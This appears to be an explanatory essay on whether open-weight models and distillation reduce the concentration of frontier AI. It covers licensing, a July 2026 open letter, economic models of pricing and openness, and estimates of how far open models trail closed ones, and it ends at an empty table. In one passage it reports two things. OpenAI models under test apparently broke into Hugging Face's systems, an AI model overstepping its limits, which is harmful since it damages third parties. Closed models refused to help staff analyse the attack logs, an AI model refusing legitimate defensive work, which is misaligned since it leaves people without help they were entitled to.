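# Can open-weight models and distillation counter the concentration of frontier AI capability?

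## The argument for open weights and distillation as a remedy for concentration

A small number of companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models that the public can use. They sell access to the models but don't release them. Critics worry about who profits from this arrangement and who decides what the technology may do. One proposed remedy is for developers to release capable models as files that anyone can download and run, and to keep those models close to the frontier through distillation, which means training a cheap model on the outputs of a better one. The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached at a given date. Supporters of this remedy include chip makers, start-ups, academics and, since July 2026, two of the three companies whose position it would weaken.

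### What a developer releases, and what it keeps

A language model is a very large network of simple processing units. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is a smaller job, in which developers give the model worked examples of tasks, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones, until it follows instructions, writes usable code or declines dangerous requests. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. "Compute" is the calculation that all of this requires and, by extension, the chips and power.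 Tokens, which are words or pieces of words, are the units used to count and price text.

Pre-training is a one-time cost for each model, while inference costs money with every query. Anyone who downloads a finished model avoids the cost of pre-training but has to pay for inference.

A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a licensed partner controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can log, charge for or refuse those requests, and can change or withdraw the model at short notice. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware, retrain it and remove its safeguards (the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with serious harm) without asking permission. The download usually does not include the training data or the full training code, so users can alter the model but could not rebuild it.

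An "open source" model requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It also requires permission to use the system for any purpose. Most well-known "open" models do not meet this definition. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build one of the exceptions, lists the OLMo and Pythia families as models that come with data and code. It treats openness as a spectrum that includes Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their data. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) found that companies often used "open" as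 an aspiration or a marketing term, with no agreed meaning.

Open weights also come with licences, some more restrictive than others. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly anything. According to Lambert's comparison, the licence for the Chinese model Kimi K3 requires businesses that sell inference on it to sign a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue, and the terms for early versions of Google's Gemma let Google restrict use remotely. Courts have hardly tested these terms. If they are enforceable, a developer can publish its weights and still claim some of the income from them and keep some control over their use.

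In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model (the teacher), stores its answers, often with the intermediate reasoning, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so anyone who can buy access to a closed model can use it as a teacher. Distillation can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art one. But it also notes that distillation cannot directly advance the best capabilities, because the student needs a better model to learn from.

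### Three things that a few companies can hold

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that few organisations can build the best models, that few collect the income from them, or that few decide who may use them and how. These often occur together but don't have to, and open weights affect them to very different degrees.

The ability to build leading AI systems depends on chips, money and people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and more recent estimates run into the billions. Staff are scarce too. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that leading AI companies now pay more than ten times as much as universities, up from two or three times a decade ago.

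Anthropic and OpenAI earn revenue by selling access to models that only they hold, and they can charge a premium as long as customers have no good substitute.

Control over use gets less attention than money, but there were several examples of it in 2026. According to Heath, when Anthropic released its Fable model, it sent certain requests, including anything resembling AI research or distillation, to a weaker model without telling users. US export controls then forced Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, the models refused on security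 grounds, so the staff used open models on their own machines. These restrictions may each have had a decent reason, but in each case someone other than the user made the decision, and the user could not appeal it.

Publishing a model's weights almost immediately changes who controls it, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It affects income indirectly, depending on whether paying customers switch or at least threaten to. It does least to spread the ability to build models, because a downloader gets the product of a pre-training run without the chips, data or staff needed to produce the next one. Distillation has the same weakness, since the student's developer relies on a teacher that somebody else built. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits distillation, together with methods for spreading training across many sites, with making many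 AI projects less dependent on large central computing facilities. A team that starts from a good open model can do serious post-training work on a modest budget. The two sides disagree in large part about whether this amounts to building at the frontier or only following it at a lower price.

### The open letter of July 2026

The best-known recent statement of the case is an open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A week earlier Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors were alarmed and policymakers in Washington began discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI, as Shepard reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). The letter focuses on American leadership throughout and mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

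The signatories begin with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet, and ask for AI to develop in a similar way. They argue that if many organisations can adapt a capable model and offer it to customers, then model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and application companies will all face competition, which will lower prices and spread the gains. They add that most everyday tasks do not need the best model, so a hospital or a factory could save money by running a small, specialised model for routine work and paying frontier prices only for hard problems.

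The signatories also argue that an organisation that builds its work around one provider's closed model can become locked in, and may lose what it has built if the provider changes course. If it has the weights, it can keep its own data, adapt the model to its needs and run it wherever it likes. On safety, they argue that closed models can suffer breaches, misuse or failures that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of such models creates single points of failure. They say that many independent researchers with access to the weights would find more of the faults. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot take a release back and modified copies are hard to trace, but they respond that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have.

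The letter contains no figures, though its arguments rest on assumptions that need them. Open models provide effective competition only if customers regard them as real substitutes. Control is worth most to an organisation that can afford the hardware. One that rents an open model from a cloud company can choose between providers, which is better than having only one, but it still depends on a provider. The argument about single points of failure seems weaker than the signatories suggest. If much of the economy came to rely on the same two or three downloaded models, a flaw in one of them would also be widespread, and nobody could push a fix to every copy.

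In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) was surprised only by the passage on distillation. The signatories call distillation a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they would leave to targeted legal and commercial rules. They do not say how to distinguish the two. This matters a good deal for the remedy because the strongest available teacher will often be a closed model.

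Their requests of government are fairly modest. They want more access to compute for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They do not promise to release anything themselves.

### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* launched with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described them as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI signed about a day later and was among the 32 signatories listed in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published on 25 July. Google joined the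 same weekend. By 2 August, Willison counted 235 signatories, now including Amazon. Microsoft, which coordinated the letter, closed the list at more than 270. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he opposed a ban but doubted that broad access would help defenders more than attackers.

Most of the signatories would make money from what they are asking for. Every additional model that people run adds to demand for Nvidia's chips. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, so the users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers over time. Replit, which sells a coding and design service built on other companies' models, wants those models to be cheap. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini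 that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Lambert describes the general motive with an old phrase from the software business, that companies like to commoditise their complements. A firm that sells chips or applications gains when the models its customers must buy alongside them get cheaper.

OpenAI's and Google's reasons for signing the letter are less clear, since cheap substitutes threaten what they sell. It seems plausible, as Forlini guesses, that OpenAI fears a government that decides which models companies may offer, after Washington forced Anthropic's models off the market in June. Both companies also gave up little by signing, since they already release open-weight models (OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma) while keeping their best ones closed, and nothing in the letter would oblige them to change that.

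A list of more than 270 names is weak evidence that the argument is right. It mostly shows that firms which would benefit from cheap models want them. Their self-interest does not make them wrong, though. Somebody has to pay for free models, and a chip maker with a commercial reason to keep paying may be more dependable than a funder acting on principle.

### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski co-founded the data company Databricks and the search company Perplexity, both of which signed the July letter. His case is more about who gets to do research than about prices. He is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, which funds open AI research. Heath reported in *The AI frontier is closing* (2026) that people at a meeting Laude convened in San Francisco on 30 June 2026 kept returning to how talent, compute and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed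 companies.

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay by Konwinski, dates from the day after that meeting. It grants that advanced AI could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the instinct to keep it in few hands is reasonable. But Konwinski argues that people have stopped considering the downside, a "permissioned frontier" where scientists can do leading work only if a handful of private companies allow it. He cites Anthropic's undisclosed downgrading of some users, which the company reversed after criticism. He objects less to the policy than to the assumption that the decision was Anthropic's to make. He also thinks secrecy is bad for safety, because medicine and aviation became safer through outsiders being able to find and point out mistakes.

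Konwinski's historical model is the internet. Telecommunications companies had strong incentives to build closed networks, but the internet stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on. The comparison is appealing but leaves out cost. People can use a protocol for decades at almost no further expense once it is written. A frontier model costs billions by Konwinski's own account, and a better one replaces it within months, so someone would have to keep paying for new models to keep the frontier open.

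Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and willing companies, that would give leading researchers frontier-scale compute and access to the best models outside the closed companies. He does not expect it to match those companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will push researchers towards designs, safety techniques and tests that richer organisations overlook. There is some tension between that hope and his call for frontier-scale compute, but the more modest aim of doing useful research with less compute looks achievable. According to Heath, one of the 15 research teams with early Laude grants built a benchmark (a standard test of what models can do) that Amodei mentioned at the launch of Claude 4. A small grant can therefore influence what the largest companies aim at. It can also improve their products, which Konwinski says should not be the only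 purpose of academic work.

His commons is meant to expand the ability to build models, which releasing weights helps least. The two proposals fit together better than their shared label, "openness," suggests, but they would cost different people different amounts, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

### Five claims to test

Put together, the case for open weights and distillation rests on five claims about the world.

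1. Open models stay near the frontier. The relevant evidence is the lag, meaning the time between the first closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it, along with experiments on how much of a teacher's ability a student really picks up.
2. People can afford to run them. This is a question of hardware costs, of what hosting companies charge per token, and of how much capability survives in models small enough for ordinary machines.
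3. Their use weakens the leaders' position. Download counts say little here. Better evidence would be customers switching, closed-model prices falling in response, or the leaders' revenues and margins suffering.
4. Someone keeps paying to make them. Company accounts, licence terms and the record of who has stopped releasing weights all bear on this, as do the budgets of governments and foundations.
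5. The added harm is tolerable. Safety tests on models with their safeguards removed, and reports of real attacks, have to be set against what the same people could already do with closed models or older open ones.

How much each claim matters depends on the kind of concentration. A bank that wants a model nobody can switch off can use one that is a year old, provided it can afford to run it, but a university group that wants to do frontier research needs a newer one. The claims also conflict with one another. If open models took enough income from the leaders, the leaders would have less to spend on the models that serve as teachers, and distillation would have less to copy. If open models took almost none, the leaders would keep producing teachers, but the income would remain concentrated. The remedy needs a balance between these outcomes, and it is not obvious that such a balance would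 be stable.

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

Meta's LLaMA began the current line of open-weight models, which American and European developers led at first. Since DeepSeek-R1, most of the prominent releases have come from China. The dates below come from Lambert, except the last, which is from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

- February 2023: LLaMA (Meta), with Llama 2 following in July
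- September 2023: Mistral 7B (Mistral, France)
- July 2024: Llama 3.1 (Meta)
- December 2024: DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, China)
- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model
- April 2025: the Qwen3 family (Alibaba, China)
- July 2025: Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, China)
- August 2025: gpt-oss (OpenAI)
- February 2026: GLM-5 (Zhipu, China)
- July 2026: Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI)
- August 2026: GLM-5.3 (Zhipu)
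- 4 November 2026: public weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI)

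## What economic theory predicts when model weights are open

A nearly free substitute limits how much the seller of a better product can charge, because customers will settle for the substitute if the better product costs too much.

### How an open model limits the price of a closed one

Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to a customer. An open model succeeds 70% of the time and costs $1 to run, so on average it leaves the customer $6 better off. A closed model succeeds 80% of the time, which is worth $8 on average before the customer pays for it. To match the open model, it must also leave the customer at least $6 better off, so its seller can charge at most $2. If the task is worth $1,000, the open model leaves the customer $699 better off and the closed model is worth $800 before payment, so the seller can charge up to $101. Without an open model, the customer's only alternative is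 to leave the task undone, so the seller can charge up to $8 for the $10 task and $800 for the $1,000 task.

In general:

highest price = cost of the open model + (difference in success rates × value of the task)

| | Task worth $10 | Task worth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No open model | $8 | $800 |
| Open model succeeds 70% of the time | $2 | $101 |
| Open model succeeds 78% of the time | $1.20 | $21 |

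The open model lowers the ceiling by 87% for the valuable task and by 75% for the $10 task. But the seller can still charge about 100 times the open model's cost for the valuable task, compared with only twice that cost for the $10 task. In that sense, open models hold down prices for routine work far more than for high-value work. Usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fits this pattern. *State of AI* (2026) found closed models mostly in high-value tasks and open ones in high-volume, cheaper work. If distillation brings the open model closer to the frontier, as in the last row of the table, the ceiling falls by another 80 cents for the routine task and $80 for the valuable one.

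The example assumes that a failure costs nothing beyond the fee and that the customer gets one attempt. If failing at the $1,000 task also did $1,000 of damage, the ceiling would rise from $101 to $201. If the customer could instead check each answer for free and try again, with each attempt independent, the open model would need 1.43 attempts on average and the closed one 1.25, so the ceiling would be about $1.14 however much the task was worth. Real work falls between these cases, because checking takes time and a model that fails once often fails again in the same way. The premium should therefore last longest where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, and shrink sooner in work such as programming, where automatic tests catch many errors.

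### When the rival is a distilled model

A seller can rarely charge by the value of the task, so it posts one price per token for everyone. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models how customers then divide between a better, more expensive model and a worse, cheaper one. Customers choose the better model if the value they place on quality is at least the difference in price divided by the difference in quality. With the numbers above, a closed price of $2 keeps every customer whose task is worth $10 or more, while a price of $101 keeps only those with tasks worth $1,000 or more. Nobody uses either model for a task worth less than $1.43. Unless the seller offers several models, it has to choose between a wide market at a low price and a narrow one at a high price.

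Sen and colleagues then let the competitor build its model by buying the incumbent's outputs at the posted price. Buying more outputs improves the competitor's model, with diminishing returns, but it never quite matches the incumbent's. They assume that training data from elsewhere would be more expensive or worse, so a competitor that distils always enters with a model at least as good as one that does not. The incumbent can lose substantial income, and in some cases customers gain. When the incumbent's price is low, the competitor has to compete on quality, and a small price increase leads it to distil more. Above a certain point, further increases lead it to distil less, because it can win customers with a cheap, mediocre model.

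In this model, if the incumbent can detect distillation, a large enough fine stops it altogether, but the incumbent can then charge monopoly prices again. If the incumbent cannot detect distillation, it can distil its own model and undercut the copy. When releasing this cheaper version costs almost nothing, the threat of release alone keeps the competitor out. Customers then have only the original model at its original price, which is the worst outcome for them.

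That last result holds only if the competitor has to earn a profit from its model. No incumbent can drive published weights out of the market, because any hosting company can sell access to them at close to the cost of running them. A distilled model with open weights should therefore limit prices more reliably than a closed one, but a developer has less to gain from making an open one.

### Contestable markets and generic medicines

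An open model can hold prices down even if customers do not switch to it. According to contestable-market theory, which economists developed around 1980, even a monopolist will price competitively if another firm could enter, undercut it and leave without losing its investment. Alderson applies this loosely to AI in the blog post *Open weights are quietly closing up*, arguing that if the leading companies raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would move to open models, especially for less demanding work. Alderson concedes that the theory requires almost no sunk costs, meaning costs that a firm cannot recover when it leaves, and that training a frontier model involves very large ones.

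The concession is more damaging for training than for hosting. A company that hosts an existing open model can rent chips and stop renting them if demand falls, which is fairly close to the textbook case of a contestable market. A company that trains a new model can't recover that money if it leaves the market. Open weights therefore make the market contestable only up to the quality of the best model available for download. As closed models improve, that model falls further behind unless someone pays to train a new open one.

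Alderson also compares open models to generic medicines. Once cheap generics are available, drug companies cut their prices towards the generic price and concentrate on new treatments that are a step ahead. The comparison illustrates both the price ceiling and the pressure to keep improving. But unlike a generic, which contains the same active ingredient as the original, an open model is usually somewhat worse than the best closed one, so it should put less pressure on prices.

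Patents are a bigger difference. A drug company normally has years of legal protection in which to recover its costs before generics arrive. AI developers have no similar protection against distillation, so the time they have to recover their costs depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Distillation often breaches their terms of service, but a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed under current US law, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute.

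In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open-weight models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that open weights were unlikely to change the market for advanced models substantially, because access to compute and other resources would still constrain developers. To show the scale of spending, it compared the $2.6 billion that planners had requested over six years for a national AI research facility with the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on chips in 2024 alone. NTIA did expect more competition among applications built on these models. It also warned that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it was, with a few companies still controlling most of the compute and skilled staff.

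The finding predates DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese releases that followed, so it reflects what officials expected in 2024 more than the current market. It also answers only part of the question, because open weights could limit what existing frontier developers charge even if they added no new ones.

### Why a developer would publish its weights

The analysis so far takes the open model as given, but a developer has to decide to release it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) treats that decision as a two-period game. An incumbent developer sells access to a model, and a deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts it for its users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model. The paper uses a single number, "openness", to represent everything the developer makes available that lowers the cost of adapting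 its model, including weights, documentation, tools and permissions.

In the first period the incumbent chooses how open to be and whether to charge a high or a low fee. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model, and more effort means more use. In the second period the entrant charges the low fee, and the deployer either stays or switches. Openness helps the incumbent at first, because cheaper adaptation leads to more paid use. Later it also helps the entrant, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations with the new model. What holds the deployer back is experience: it has learned how the incumbent's model behaves, and in the basic version none of that knowledge carries over to a different model. The deployer stays if

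k × Q ≥ η

where Q is how much it used the model in the first period, k is how much it learns from each unit of use, and η is the incumbent's first-period openness.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on k. When the deployer learns little, keeping it would cost too much, so the incumbent publishes everything, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave (Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest"). When learning is stronger, keeping the deployer is worthwhile, so the incumbent publishes less while still charging the high fee ("Defend"). When learning is stronger still, the incumbent switches to the low fee and publishes more, relying on heavy early use to tie the deployer to its model ("Dominate"). In the example that Xu and colleagues plot, openness falls from its maximum of 1.5 to about 0.3 when the incumbent starts to defend, rises gradually to about 0.4, and then jumps to about 1.1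 when the incumbent cuts the fee. So a developer may publish a lot either because it has given up on keeping a customer or because it is confident of keeping one.

This makes the effect of a law requiring full openness hard to predict. Such a law changes nothing under Harvest and makes society as a whole better off under Defend. Under Dominate it can backfire. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer the low fee and raises it. The deployer may then do less adaptation than before, even though it has become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss exceeds the later gain from easier switching. In their plotted example, the trap appears only in about the top 4% of the range of k they consider, and it can vanish if the deployer's experience is useful with other models too. The trap is a reason to watch how developers change their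 prices after such a law, but a weak argument against openness in general.

Subsidies can cause a similar problem in this economic model. If the government pays part of the deployer's fee, the incumbent may raise the fee by more than the subsidy and publish less, leaving the deployer worse off. Merging the incumbent with the deployer removes the fee between them but shuts out the entrant's model. The merger helps users when learning is strong and can hurt them when it is weak.

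Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to concentration. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so nobody in the game has to pay for a better one. They also assume that the deployer pays the developer for access even when the model is open, as customers do when Alibaba hosts its own Qwen models for them. The game therefore leaves out companies that download the weights and pay the developer nothing.

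According to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), the firms that gain from openness are those with a moderate range of products that work with the model. Small firms with few such products prefer to keep the model closed and earn money immediately, while firms that already dominate those products gain little from outside contributions. A developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that start-ups are unlikely to give models away because "the model itself is all they have". But Moonshot is a start-up that publishes its weights, so this explanation must be incomplete.

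In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use data from Hugging Face to study companies' motive for releasing open models. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to a long-term benefit, in which outside developers adapt the model and its owner learns from their work to build a better model that attracts more users. But they infer the size of this benefit by assuming that the releases were worth their cost to the companies, so the gap could also be filled by other benefits, such as extra sales of cloud services or favour with a government.

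### What happens when regulators reward openness

Some laws treat open models more leniently. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties. Such laws have to define how open a model must be to qualify. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study that choice in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, using a model with a regulator and two firms. A "generalist" owns a general-purpose model of a given quality, and a "specialist" can improve it for a particular field. The regulator announces an openness threshold and a penalty for falling short of it, which can represent the cost of complying with rules that open models are exempt from. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue, the generalist decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

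Opening a model makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve, but leaves the specialist paying more of the cost of running it. The generalist gives up licence income in exchange for a better reputation. Without regulation, a generalist with a better model is more likely to keep it closed, because the model can earn plenty on its own. The owner of a weak model may partly open it, because the model earns little until a specialist has improved it.

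A regulator can change this only if the penalty is larger than what the generalist would lose by opening up, and that loss grows with the threshold and the quality of the model. If the penalty is too small, the generalist pays it and stays closed, which leaves both firms worse off. If the threshold and the penalty are both extreme, the generalist withdraws the model. Qiu and colleagues find that, between these extremes, regulation can benefit both firms when the model is weak. When the model is strong, regulation can still encourage the specialist to do more, but at the generalist's expense.

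The prediction that the best models stay closed depends heavily on Qiu and colleagues' assumptions that releasing a better model costs more and that a developer gains from openness only through reputation. A chip maker that gives away a model to sell more chips has a quite different reward. The game also includes only one generalist, so it has no competing developers and cannot show whether openness would make the top of the market less concentrated.

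### Who pays for the next frontier model?

The main economic objection to open weights is that they let some companies benefit from training that others paid for. According to an article in Palladium, research and training can account for more than half of the compute costs at major AI companies. A firm that hosts an open-weight model avoids those costs and can charge less. If the original developers have to match its prices, they cannot recover what they spent on training and have less reason to train the next model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes an extreme case in which providers that face no obstacles to competition cut their prices until none earns anything, and then leave the market. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" for discouraging investment at the frontier.

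A developer can charge for an advance only while its model is ahead, but customers keep benefiting after open models catch up. An advance can therefore easily be worth more to the world than it cost and still lose money for the company that made it. Economists make the same argument for patents and public funding of science. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, does not account for this when replying to Ball that customers who value frontier capability will keep paying for it despite free alternatives, and that if they stop paying, the frontier was not worth its price.

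Whether open models deter investment in frontier models depends largely on how long the developer stays ahead. Suppose that a developer spends $3 billion on a model that succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the best open one and costs the same to run, and that customers bring it tasks worth $10 billion a month. Its advantage is worth at most $1 billion a month, so it needs to stay ahead for at least three months to recover its costs. If distillation halves the advantage, it needs at least six. In practice it would need longer, because it cannot charge every customer the maximum. Competition from open models also encourages investment, because a developer whose older models have free substitutes earns little from them and has to release better ones, while a secure monopolist could wait. So open models might speed up investment when they follow at some distance and deter it when they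 follow too closely.

Copying may also be less complete than the objection assumes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, points out that small errors add up over long tasks. If a distilled model has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what its teacher would have done, it will do so at least once in about 63% of 100-step tasks. It may then fail to recover, because it was trained only on the path its teacher took. Taboga does not consider this argument decisive.

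Developers can also earn money from service, since customers pay for reliability, security, software tools and a company they can hold to a contract. Taboga notes that publishing the weights provides none of these, which helps explain how an established developer could keep its customers after an equally good open model appeared. Service income is a weaker answer to the free-rider objection, because a hosting company could in time build an equally good service around someone else's model. The prospect of that income therefore doesn't necessarily give a company a reason to spend billions on training.

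The third reply is that companies selling complementary products will pay for open models. Stout gives the example of Linux, the free operating system that became the foundation for Android and much of cloud computing, while the businesses around it made the profits. Nvidia has this kind of motive for backing open models. A cloud company has less reason to pay, because its competitors can host the same weights. Linux was also much cheaper to produce than a frontier model, and Taboga stresses that companies create open-weight models through expensive training runs and publish them for strategic reasons.

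If sales of chips and cloud services pay for open models, the frontier may keep advancing, but the income will not necessarily be spread more widely. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj analyse competition in AI by asking whether firms can control the knowledge they create and whether newcomers need infrastructure that established firms can withhold. On that view, a company that cannot keep its model to itself loses profits to whoever owns the infrastructure. Taboga likewise expects open weights to shift profits within the industry rather than remove them. Open weights could take income from OpenAI and Anthropic and pass much of it to Nvidia and a few cloud companies. Customers would still pay less for AI, but open weights might do little for people who worry mainly about a handful of very rich companies.

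Theory cannot predict how far this would go, or whether the developers would still recover their costs. Both depend on how large the gap between open and closed models is, how long it lasts, and how much paid work is valuable enough, and hard enough to check, that customers will pay more for slightly better quality.

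## How far open-weight models trail the best closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Other methods give estimates from two to ten months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and dates, and some from different definitions of "behind".

### How to compute a lag

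Raschka takes scores from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched in October. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December and 177 days behind on 3 December.

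| Open-weight model | Weights public | Counting from | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

The first three starting dates are the days on which OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5.5.

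All of these figures describe past gaps. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No open-weight model had matched that, so nobody could say how long its lead would last.

Comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 requires a common scale, because most tests become too easy within a few years. The Progress Index gets one from item response theory, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*. Exam boards use the same statistics to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and looks for the numbers that best predict the scores. A common version is:

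expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a framework of this kind, which places models and tests on one scale even when the models took different tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

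The closed frontier rises in jumps, so a small difference in score can add months to a lag or leave it unchanged. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If it had scored two points lower, it would have counted as level with GPT-5 and more than eight months behind. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, so a two-point difference is well within the error.

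### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 ECI points, behind the best closed models. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated those figures to four months and 8 points for the period since January. A single model's lag can vary a lot, so the extra month is weak evidence that the gap is growing.

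Edwards and Emberson compare 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. That seems inconsistent with a four-month lag. The discrepancy may arise partly because the lag is measured from when a closed model reached a score that open models have since matched, while the points measure the distance to the current leader, which may have just jumped ahead.

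A spring 2026 analysis measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points in total. Each data point is the time between the first closed model passing a score threshold and the first open model passing it, with thresholds usually set 5 percentage points apart. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and widened afterwards.

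Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, their August report for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose a set of tests for each, scale each test so that the best score is 100, and average the results. In the first era, when developers mostly made models larger, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open model closed that gap until Llama 3.1 in July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era, and an open model matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

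Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era. But this rests on only three eras, and the fall from 8.5 months to six is well short of a halving. They also measure how long open models take to match the first leading model of an era, rather than the newest one. The leading companies released a model every 120 days on average during the reasoning era, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released one every 51 days in the current era. In both eras, the leaders released two or three more models before an open model matched the first. So open developers may well be copying each breakthrough faster without getting any closer to the newest model.

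In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) judged in February that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models was steady at about six months, and that it would most likely be six to nine months in future. Lambert was surprised that the gap hadn't widened, since many people expected the leading American companies to pull away because they have much more money, compute and data.

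In June, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applied much the same calculation as Raschka's to an older index and put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. Cloutier and colleagues report six months for the same model, counting from GPT-5.2, which they had chosen to mark the start of an era. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can handle and estimated a lag of 4.4 months.

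| Date of estimate | Yardstick | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
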